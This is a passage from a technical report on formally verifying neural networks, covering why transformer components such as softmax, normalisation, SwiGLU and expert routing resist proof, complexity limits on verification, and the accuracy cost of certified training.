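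Easier substitutes exist. Ataei notes that solvers can find the exact worst case for sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that gives many tokens a share of exactly zero. Fixing in advance which tokens each head reads would remove the query-key product, but the head could no longer choose tokens by their content. Better descriptions of the possible values may also help. Hybrid constrained zonotopes, an existing extension of zonotopes, add on/off symbols and constraints to represent ReLUs exactly, but computing exact bounds then takes exponential time. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei) proposes a faster approximation, but it may be too loose for language models without further work.

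### Normalisation

Jimmy Lei Ba, Jamie Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton introduced layer normalisation in 2016 to shorten training. It rescales each vector using only that vector's own mean and spread, whereas batch normalisation uses statistics from a whole batch of examples, which was awkward for recurrent networks. Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich proposed a cheaper version, RMS normalisation, in 2019. They dropped the subtraction of the mean and reported similar quality with less running time. For a vector with d entries, it computes

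yᵢ = gᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + c),

where gᵢ is a learned weight and c a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The denominator depends on every entry of the vector, including xᵢ. Suppose the only uncertainty is the vector's overall scale, which can vary from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal size. Normalisation cancels the scale, so the output hardly changes. A verifier that tracks the numerator and denominator as separate ranges does not account for this cancellation. If both range from 0.5 to 1.5, it must allow any ratio from 0.33 to 3, although the true ratio is always about 1. The problem is worse for vectors close to zero, because normalisation magnifies small changes to them by up to 1/√c, or about 316 if c is 10⁻⁵.

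The α,β-CROWN team avoided this division in the contest's vision transformers by using batch normalisation, which is linear after training. Ataei avoids it by perturbing the tokens after normalisation and, when he relates a head to the model's final scores, by holding the last normalisation's scale fixed.

Normalisation also helps with proofs. Before the learned weights are applied, its output has length at most √d, however large the input. Each attention or feed-forward block therefore starts from a bounded set, even if the bounds on everything before it are useless.

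### Smooth and gated activations

GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth curve shaped like a ReLU with a rounded corner. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it in 2016 and justified it mainly by better results on image, language and speech tasks. A verifier can split a ReLU into two exactly linear cases, "on" and "off", but GELU has no linear pieces. A verifier can instead cut the curve into shorter stretches and enclose each between straight lines, as α,β-CROWN does, though some error remains in every stretch.

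Most recent language models use a gated unit instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several. A gated unit computes two linear expressions from its input, a and b, applies a non-linear function to a, and multiplies the result by b. In SwiGLU, the unit's output is

a · sigmoid(a) · b,

where the sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. GEGLU uses GELU for the gate, and ReGLU uses ReLU. SwiGLU was the most widely used version in recent language models by 2024, according to *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3 among the models with SwiGLU and Google's Gemma among those with GEGLU.

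For a verifier, multiplying by b is a bigger problem than the smooth gate. In ReGLU, the gate is an ordinary ReLU. If the gate is off, the output is zero. If it is on, the output is ab, a product of two varying numbers, so the network is not linear even when every gate is fixed as on or off. The slope with respect to b also grows without limit as a grows. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, likewise notes that no constant limits how much SwiGLU can amplify a change over all possible inputs, although one exists for any bounded set of inputs. The normalisation before each feed-forward block keeps its inputs within such a set.

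Shazeer trained otherwise identical 12-layer models, with equal parameter counts and computation, to fill in missing stretches of text. The table gives their final loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Feed-forward unit | Loss | Product of two varying numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | no |
| GELU | 1.679 | no |
| Swish (SwiGLU's gate alone) | 1.683 | no |
| Bilinear (a · b) | 1.648 | yes |
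| ReGLU | 1.645 | yes |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | yes |
| GEGLU | 1.633 | yes |

By the end of training, the smooth curves alone did no better than ReLU. Nearly all of the improvement came from the product, which gave about 70% of SwiGLU's gain even without a gate function. In this test, a model builder could therefore have kept ReLU instead of GELU with almost no increase in loss. Replacing SwiGLU with ReLU would have raised the loss by 0.041 and perplexity (e to the power of the loss) by about 4%.

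### Depth

Kaiming He and colleagues made very deep networks practical in 2015 with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output. They wanted accuracy to keep improving as they added layers, and trained image classifiers with up to 152. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, while some large language models have more than a hundred. The residual connections themselves don't make verification harder, since linear bounds represent addition exactly.

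Each layer starts from the previous layer's loose bounds, and in attention the error grows with the square of the half-widths. If half-widths started at 0.1 and doubled at every layer, the score error of 8εₓε_y would grow from 0.08 in the first layer to 5.12 in the fourth. A change to one token also spreads, and Huang and colleagues observe that every position in the text varies from the second attention layer onwards.

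Researchers measured how far they could move one word's vector and still prove that a review classifier gave the same answer. On Yelp reviews, this distance, or radius, averaged 0.32 with one layer, 0.22 with two and 0.14 with three. On a set of film reviews, it fell from 0.47 to 0.28. Each depth was a separately trained model, so the deeper ones may be more fragile, and loose bounds may not explain the whole decline. Accuracy on Yelp rose by only 0.2 percentage points between one layer and three, so a designer could have chosen the shallow model for this task and lost almost no accuracy, but depth improves language modelling far more.

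### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), in which a Google team introduced the modern form, presents the design as a way to give a model many more parameters without a matching increase in computation per token.

Routing makes the network's output jump. If one expert outputs 1, another outputs 5, and the router scores them almost equally, a tiny change to the input can replace the 1 with the 5. Any bound on how fast the output changes with the input fails at such a jump. A verifier has to prove that the router picks the same experts throughout the input set, or check each possible choice separately. If a layer picks 8 of 128 experts, there are 1.4 × 10¹² possible choices for each token, though a small input set would reach few of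 them.

One benchmark in the verification contest comes from database software with a similar design, in which a first network chooses which of several others will answer. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark's designers found this switch inconvenient or impossible for existing tools to handle, so they trained one larger network to do the whole job. A language-model developer could likewise train a dense model, in which every token passes through every weight, but would lose the saving in computation. Where a verifier can prove that the routing stays fixed, the sparse model may be easier to verify, because only the chosen experts need bounds.

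### Text in, text out

OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 explains why the model predicts one token at a time: splitting the probability of a text into next-token probabilities makes it practical both to compute and to sample from. It also means that the inputs are sequences of discrete symbols. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷

possible inputs of just ten tokens. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years. For inputs of 1,000 tokens, the number is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box has to try every input in the worst case, so it can cover a large set only if that set has some structure to exploit.

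A small set of inputs can be checked one by one. If each of ten words in a sentence has five permitted synonyms, each word has six options including the original, which gives 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. Running a small model on all of them amounts to a proof for that sentence. With twenty such words there are 3.7 × 10¹⁵ versions, which is too many to run. Researchers therefore often replace the list with a continuous region of vectors, which bound propagation can handle. The contest's sentence benchmark uses such a region.

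Agarwal and colleagues instead approximate a one-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler model for which exact algorithms exist. Building the automaton still requires enumeration, because they record the transformer's output on every pairing of a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a maximum length of one gives 2.5 billion pairs, and a maximum length of two gives about 6 × 10¹⁸.

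Text generation is also hard to verify because each output token becomes part of the next input. If a verifier can prove that the model's top choice is the same at every step, it has only one continuation to follow. If two choices remain possible at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ continuations, or about 10³⁰. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so when the system samples tokens at random, "the model never writes this sentence" is false for almost any sentence. A provable statement would have to limit the sentence's probability instead. A classifier avoids these problems because it gives one answer in a single run, but it cannot write text.

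### Rounding

Developers train and run large models with short number formats. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017), by researchers at Nvidia and Baidu, recommended 16-bit numbers because they halve the memory needed and run faster on suitable processors. Some hardware now also supports 8-bit formats. Most verifiers still assume exact real numbers.

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. Google's 16-bit format, bfloat16, has no number between 256 and 258. If a processor rounds after each step, then (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Different processors add long sums in different orders, and the order can also change on a single processor when the number of user requests in a batch changes. The same weights and prompt can therefore produce slightly different scores, and occasionally a different token.

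Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding can invalidate actual certificates. The certifier he studied uses a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that the winning class's lead never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If the lead exceeds Lε, no input change of size ε or less can change the answer. The certifier's code has been formally proved correct, but the proof assumes exact real-number arithmetic.

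Murray found pairs of inputs that broke its guarantees on all three image classifiers he tried. With 32-bit arithmetic, this happened only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter. With 16-bit arithmetic, it happened at radii between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. He found no failures among ordinary test images with 32-bit arithmetic at the radii normally used for these models, 0.141 to 0.3.

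He then deliberately altered the networks by adding a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds away the small differences that decide the class. The altered digit classifier still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still approved 9,549 images, of which at least 24 had a nearby image that the network classified differently. For the colour-image classifier there were 370 such cases, or 7.9% of its certificates. Rounding is thus a minor problem for small networks trained in the usual way, but a serious one if somebody has tampered with the weights.

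The remedy is to also bound the rounding error over the whole neighbourhood. Murray's method does this in milliseconds per image and, on four of the five image models, reduces certified accuracy only slightly. It requires activations that a computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU. That rules out sigmoid and tanh and, for the same reason, GELU, SwiGLU and softmax.

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, including networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% wrongly, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Rounding errors in such code can be subtle. One test program computes x/(|x| + 1), which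 never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at a slightly larger input.

The contest's organisers had to decide what counts as the true output. In 2026 they ran every claimed counterexample on a CPU with one fixed version of a standard program. If a counterexample broke the property only when they allowed an error of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it kept its points, but the organisers did not mark another tool's proof wrong because of it. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because another machine could still round differently. A frontier model may run on several kinds of processor, so a complete proof would have to cover each one separately or allow for enough rounding error to cover them all.

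### What the designers weighed

The designers did not give verifiability as a reason for any of these components. This is hardly surprising for the older ones, because layer normalisation, GELU, modern expert routing and the transformer all date from 2016 or 2017, when researchers were only beginning to verify non-trivial networks. The first verifier for transformers came in 2020.

SwiGLU is a better test, because Shazeer proposed it in that same year and developers adopted it afterwards. His paper compares loss, scores on language tasks and computation, and finds the gated units simple to implement with "no apparent computational drawbacks". Shazeer offers no explanation for their success beyond "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons as poorly understood. *MosaicBERT* (2023), which presents a language model designed for fast training,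 justifies its gated units by a better trade-off between quality and training time. The developers measured quality and efficiency but not ease of proof, so they did not reject an easily verified design on its merits.

Some choices made for speed may help verification by accident. Quantisation stores weights, and sometimes activations, as small integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits, so the order of additions no longer matters, although many systems convert back to floating-point numbers between layers. Other difficulties remain. In the contest's traffic-sign networks, nearly every weight is 1 or −1, but the networks also apply a sign function, whose output jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and a verifier has to handle that jump just as it handles the jumps in expert routing. Sparsity sets many weights to zero, so errors accumulate over fewer terms. In language models, each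 token also draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so if only the last word of a prompt varies, the model's computations for the earlier words stay fixed and need no bounds.

| Component | Designers' stated reason | What a verifier must handle | Easier substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Parallel training, fast matrix products | Products of varying queries and keys, then softmax | Sparsemax; fixed attention patterns |
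| Layer or RMS normalisation | Faster training | Division by a number that depends on every entry | Batch normalisation |
| GELU | Better test results | A curve with no linear pieces | ReLU, at almost no cost in Shazeer's test |
| SwiGLU | Lower loss, unexplained | Product of two varying numbers | ReLU, with about 4% higher perplexity |
| Depth | Higher accuracy | Errors that compound | Fewer, wider layers |
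| Expert routing | More parameters for the same computation | Jumps when the chosen experts change | Dense model |
| Token-by-token generation | Practical to compute and sample | About 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens; outputs that become inputs | Single-answer classifier, for narrow tasks |
| Low precision | Less memory, more speed | Rounding that varies with the order of additions | Integer arithmetic |

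## Would a large network of any design have been hard to verify?

Replacing every hard-to-verify component of a frontier model with an easier one might produce a plain ReLU network, which a verifier can divide into exactly linear cases. Even then, no known algorithm verifies every such network in a reasonable time, and complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that none exists. For some kinds of transformer, no algorithm can verify every network, however long it runs. But these theorems concern the hardest networks of each kind, and a developer might be able to choose one that is easier to verify.

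### How a logic puzzle becomes a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is as hard as solving 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", each containing three variables or their negations. The puzzle is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. There are 2ᵏ ways to set k variables, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on the hardest formulas.

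To turn a formula into a network, let each variable be an input that equals 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not C" is then 1 − c, and the clause "A or B or not C" becomes a single neuron:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))) = 1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

If a and b are 0 and c is 1, the clause fails and y = 0. For every other assignment, c − a − b is zero or negative, so y = 1. Because of the ReLU, a clause counts only once even if two or three of its parts hold. The last layer adds up the y values of all m clauses. The sum reaches m only if the assignment satisfies every clause. Proving that the network never outputs m therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

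The inputs are real numbers, so the construction also has to exclude values between 0 and 1. The extra neurons that Katz and colleagues describe for this purpose fail to exclude ½. Manino and colleagues instead use x − ReLU(2x − 1). For x from 0 to 1, this expression is zero only at 0 and 1, so the property can require it to be zero. They turned 96 formulas into benchmark networks this way. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 600 hidden neurons, twice as many as a collision-avoidance network in the verification contest.

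Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but even a developer who knows that a network is safe may have no short proof that no counterexample exists. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving several kinds of robustness is co-NP-complete, as hard as proving that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) shows the same for proving that a language model never reveals a secret in response to any prompt up to a given length. If every safe model had a short, quickly checkable proof of its safety, NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

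### Narrow networks and few inputs

Verification can remain hard even when a network's shape is tightly restricted. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete for networks with four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1. The construction encodes a whole assignment of true and false values in the digits of that input. In base 4, a digit 1 stands for true and a digit 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131, or 29/64. Depth makes up for the missing width, because successive layers read one digit at a time and check the clauses of a logical formula, while one neuron tracks whether the input was a valid code. With one neuron per layer, verification is easy because the output can only rise or only fall as the input grows. The complexity for widths of two and three remains an open question.

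The number of inputs matters more than the size of the network. A ReLU network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons per hidden layer divides its input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and is linear on each. A verifier can check these regions one by one. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no algorithm can do substantially better in general, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. For a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the formula gives 10¹⁵ regions with five inputs and 10⁹²¹⁶ with the 3,072 inputs of a small photograph. This agrees with the contest results, in which large networks with few inputs were often easier to verify than small networks with many.

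### Transformers

For transformers, theorists usually ask whether any text can make the model give a particular answer. A method that cannot settle this question cannot verify that the model never gives that answer.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Formal Reasoning for Encoder-Only Transformers*, studied models that read a whole text and give one answer. They asked whether any text makes a given model produce a particular answer. For models that accept texts of any length and use hard attention, in which each token reads only from the tokens with the highest score, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every model.

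Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange's proof uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to decide whether a given set of tiles can fill some staircase-shaped area, of any size, from a given first tile to a given last tile, while obeying rules about which tiles may be neighbours. No algorithm solves all such puzzles. They build a transformer that treats a text as a list of tiles. Two layers work out the row and column of each tile, attention heads look up its neighbours, and a feed-forward network checks the rules. The transformer accepts a text exactly when it describes a valid tiling, so deciding whether it accepts any text would solve the puzzle.

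Verification is undecidable for simpler models too. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models with only two layers, ordinary softmax attention and no information about the order of the tokens. Such a model can test polynomial conditions on how often each token occurs. For example, it can check whether x³ − 2y² = 7, where x is the number of a's in the text and y is the number of b's. A general method for deciding whether such a model ever accepts a text would therefore also decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) shows that softmax transformers that write out intermediate steps can carry out any computation, so predicting whether one will ever write a given word is as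 hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop.

Undecidability depends on assumptions that no deployed model meets. The text must have no maximum length, and the model's numbers must become more precise as the text grows. With a fixed maximum length, an algorithm can in principle try every text. With fixed precision, the problem is decidable even for texts of unlimited length, but solving it can take an enormous amount of computation. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for fixed-precision transformers in which each head reads from exactly one position. Under standard assumptions, the running time therefore grows doubly exponentially, as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ. It grows this fast because a small transformer can check a very long count. For n = 10, the shortest text that such a model accepts can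 have more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

| Transformer | Text length | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, precision grows with the text | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Two softmax layers, no token order, growing precision | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Softmax attention with written intermediate steps | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Fixed precision, each head reads one position | Unlimited | Decidable, EXPSPACE-complete |
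| Fixed precision, repeating position codes | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXPTIME (exponential time if the computer always guesses right) |
| Hard attention | Limited | Decidable, at least NP-hard |

No real model could take in a text of 10³⁰⁸ tokens, so the most extreme results have little bearing on frontier models. The last row covers the case closest to theirs, where an algorithm is guaranteed to exist, but not necessarily a fast one.

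### Worst cases and ordinary networks

An NP-completeness theorem shows only that some networks are hard to verify. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, yet Katz and colleagues proved properties of them in 2017. Their verifier could ignore many of the ReLUs, which made its search at least ten times smaller. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) makes a similar point. A network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

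The hardness proofs also use networks built by hand to encode puzzles, and it is unclear how often ordinary training produces anything similar. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether transformers can learn such compact computations. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues successfully trained transformers on some of the non-linear counting conditions from their theory, so training can produce at least some computations of this kind.

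General-purpose models can follow instructions, which makes them hard to verify in a way that aircraft controllers are not. Suppose a prompt contains a 3-SAT formula and asks the model to answer "yes" if the assignment that follows satisfies it. If the model does this task reliably, then proving that it never answers "yes" to this formula, whatever the assignment, means proving that the formula has no solution. The argument does not depend on attention, ReLUs or any other component, so it applies to every design. Feng and Stiller prove a version of it, showing that verification is co-NP-complete even for a single transformer with fixed weights that receives the formula as the first part of its prompt.

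Any model with this ability therefore has some properties that are hard to prove, but they may not be the ones a developer cares about. For example, a filter that deletes a forbidden word from every answer guarantees that users never see the word, and proving this does not require examining the model.

### One attention layer or two

Design can change the difficulty sharply. Feng and Stiller give a fast algorithm for models in which every layer except the last looks only at a short window of neighbouring tokens, and the last layer has one attention head that reads the whole text. The head's output is a weighted average, and the model chooses between two answers according to the sign of

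f = β + (b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …),

where β is a constant, vᵢ is the value for token i and bᵢ is its positive weight. Multiplying by the denominator does not change the sign, and gives

b₁(v₁ + β) + b₂(v₂ + β) + …

Each token now makes a separate contribution, so a verifier can find the worst text by going through the positions in order and keeping track of the last few tokens, instead of trying every text.

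The algorithm is fast only if these windows are short and the vocabulary is small. If three local layers each look at two tokens, four tokens determine each contribution. That gives 4.3 billion combinations for a model that reads single bytes, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ for one with a vocabulary of 50,000.

A second head that reads the whole text makes exact verification co-NP-complete, because multiplying out two denominators produces products that link the choice of each token to the choice of every other. With a fixed number of heads, a verifier can still check the model quickly if its two answers never come close to a tie. This exception disappears when the model has two successive layers that read the whole text. Frontier models have dozens of such layers, so the known easy cases do not cover them.

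### Lattice networks

For ReLU networks, the clearest example of a design that helps is the two-level lattice network. It computes a set of linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. The two-neuron network from the worked example can take this form, with one function per group:

z = max(2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂, 0).

To prove that z ≤ 2.5, a verifier bounds each function separately and gets 2, 2, 2 and 0. These are the same four cases that branch and bound had to search for, but here they can be read directly from the weights. An upper bound always takes just one small optimisation problem per group. A lower bound can be harder, because the verifier has to search for an input at which every group has at least one small function, and the number of combinations can be large.

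*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) proved that the time to verify a lattice network grows only polynomially with its size if the number of inputs is fixed. With N linear functions and n inputs, the main factor is N²ⁿ⁺³, which is N⁷ for two inputs but impractically large for thousands. In *Fast BATLLNN* (2021), Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry halved the crucial exponent for properties that only require each output to stay within a range. Their verifier was 400 to 1,900 times faster than leading general tools on the same networks.

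A lattice network can represent any function that a ReLU network can, but it may need to be far larger. A deep ReLU network can fold its input range in half at every layer, with two neurons per layer. After 30 layers and 60 neurons, its output is a zigzag with 2³⁰, or about a billion, straight pieces, and the lattice version has to store a separate linear function for each. Ferlez and Shoukry warn that easy verification for a given network size can hide this increase in size. They also note that a lattice network can be smaller in other cases, because it stores a linear function only once even if the function applies in many separate regions. It is unknown which effect would dominate for a useful large model.

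### Networks with tight bounds

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a more general result about interval bounds, the simplest method. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ, and interval bound propagation gives its range on every box to within about δ. In the worked example, intervals gave an upper bound of 4 when the true maximum was 2. The theorem guarantees that another network has almost the same outputs and an interval bound close to 2, so loose bounds come from the particular network rather than the function it computes.

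The theorem's construction can require a very large network. A construction that works for every continuous function must be able to store independent values throughout the input space, and the number of values grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The same is true of the classical theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, yet networks of moderate size recognise photographs well because real tasks have structure that arbitrary functions lack. The size of the general construction is therefore weak evidence about how large a network a particular task needs.

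*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, 2020) extended the theorem to other activation functions and proved that no efficient procedure can construct such networks in general. A program that could quickly produce a tight network for any function could be used to solve 3-SAT. Given a function that encodes a 3-SAT formula, it would produce a network whose maximum could be read from a single pass of intervals, and that maximum would show whether the formula can be satisfied.

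Exact bounds are harder to obtain than close ones. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) concerns the triangle relaxation, which encloses each ReLU separately in the smallest possible convex region. A natural way to compute the larger of two numbers is

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives max(x, y) an upper bound of (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 although the true maximum is 1. The paper proves that no finite ReLU network can compute max(x, y) in a way that makes the relaxation exact. This does not contradict the result of Baader and colleagues, which allows an error of up to δ. A small error does not prevent a proof that one class scores higher than another by a clear margin.

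*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) extends the limit to methods that bound several neurons, or even several layers, together. No such method gives exact bounds for every network. But the paper also proves that every function a ReLU network can compute can be computed by some network for which a method of this kind, working one layer at a time, gives exact bounds.

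### Rewriting a network

A simple identity shows how a program such as Relusplitter, from the contest that Ladner and colleagues describe, can make a stable neuron unstable without changing the output. Suppose the neuron's input a always lies between 1 and 3. For every a,

a = 2 + ReLU(a − 2) − ReLU(2 − a).

Before the rewriting, the verifier's upper bound for a had no error. Both new neurons are unstable, and if the verifier encloses each of them between straight lines, the bound is too high by half a unit on average, whichever permitted slope it uses.

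Converting a network the other way, into a form that is easy to verify, is much harder. Anyone who sees the identity above can undo it, but a program that quickly found an easily verified form of every network could also solve 3-SAT quickly, as in Wang's result. So there is little hope of an efficient method that verifies every network a developer might build, either directly or by first converting it into a form that is easier to verify.

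A developer who starts from scratch does not need such a method, only one network that is both capable and easy to verify for the chosen properties. No theorem rules out such a network, even at very large sizes. But the theorems also don't guarantee that one exists at a practical size for a task like writing text, or that training would find it.

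## What accuracy is lost when a network is trained to be provable?

A developer who wants a network that is both capable and easy to verify has to find one by training. Researchers have tried this mostly on small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 2/255, the most provable network in the 2026 verification contest labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and a verifier can prove that the labels for 66.0% are both correct and robust. With ε = 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of the same images correctly.

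### How certified training works

Certified training changes the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The ordinary loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. If there are two classes and the correct one scores m points higher, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is about 0.05 when m is 3.

In the method Gowal and colleagues published in 2018, the training program also passes the box of all images within ε of the training image through the network, using interval bound propagation. This gives a lower limit on the lead. If the limit is −1, the worst-case loss is log(1 + e¹) = 1.31. The limit is a simple formula in the weights, so the program can work out how to adjust each weight to raise the limit, just as it works out how to lower the ordinary loss. Larger weights widen the intervals, so training favours small weights and weights that are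 exactly zero.

The total loss is a weighted sum:

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss).

At the start of training, the intervals are so wide that the worst-case loss does little to guide the weight updates. Training therefore begins with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lowers κ and widens the radius. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that the original method needed hundreds of passes through the training data for this gradual change. Zhouxing Shi and colleagues shortened this stage in 2021 with batch normalisation, smaller initial weights and a penalty on bounds that grow from layer to layer.

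Intervals overstate the danger, while attacks such as projected gradient descent can understate it. MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, mixes the two:

α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss).

If an attack on the image above reduces the lead to 2, the attack loss is 0.13. With α = 0.1, the mixture is 0.25. A larger α makes proofs easier and usually lowers ordinary accuracy. A related method from 2023, SABR, computes intervals only for a small box around the worst image that the attack found. Neither loss is guaranteed to bound the true worst case, but the proofs are still sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

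### The best networks beside ordinary ones

Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP for the 2026 contest. All are seven-layer convolutional networks with ReLUs, and the wide versions have more filters per layer. TinyImageNet consists of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Ladner and colleagues report results from running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

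| Data and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

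For comparison, Kaiming He and colleagues reached 93.6% on CIFAR-10 in 2015 with a 110-layer residual network. A vision transformer that Google first trained on about 300 million other images reached 99.5% in 2020. On TinyImageNet, Ethan Huynh reported 91% in 2022 for a transformer that was also first trained on a larger collection. On CIFAR-10, the standard-width certified networks score 10 to 16 percentage points lower than the ordinary networks at 2/255 and 36 to 42 points lower at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, they score 50 points lower. Provability accounts for only part of these differences, since the ordinary networks are deeper or larger and two of them were trained on far more data.

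The last column of the table shows how much a better verifier could add to certified accuracy. At 8/255, proving every undecided case would raise it only from 35.5% to 36.8%. Nearly all the loss at this radius therefore comes from the network, which gets many images wrong or changes its answer within the permitted range. The verifier matters more at 2/255, where the wide network's true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6% and the standard-width network's is between 66.0% and 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, even though fewer proofs about it finish in time.

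### Accuracy bought with verification time

The newer training methods recover accuracy partly by producing networks that are harder to verify. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and tested them with CROWN bounds alone, without using branch and bound to split the problem into cases. This certified 53.2% of images for a network trained purely on intervals, about the same as the published result. For MTL-IBP, it certified only 50.1%, compared with a published 63.2% using branch and bound. For SABR, the figures were 46.3% and 62.8%. MTL-IBP and SABR, the newer methods, both gave about 80% standard accuracy, compared with 67% for interval training.

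A simple verifier therefore gains little from these improvements. SuperSimple, the contest entrant that does not split problems into cases, proved none of the 60 properties that the organisers drew from Kaulen's six networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 27.

The proofs also take a lot of computing time. Verifying a selection of MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours, and the same networks still had the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of allowing ever longer time limits.

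### The same architecture, trained differently

To separate the effect of training from that of architecture, researchers have to train one architecture in several ways. The contest's CORA benchmark uses a network with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, trained in three ways: normally, with intervals, and with set-based training. Of the benchmark's 180 properties, α,β-CROWN proved 25 and refuted 127. The contest's totals combine the three training methods, so we can't tell from them which one helped. SuperSimple proved 21 of the same properties without splitting, so most of the provable ones didn't need it.

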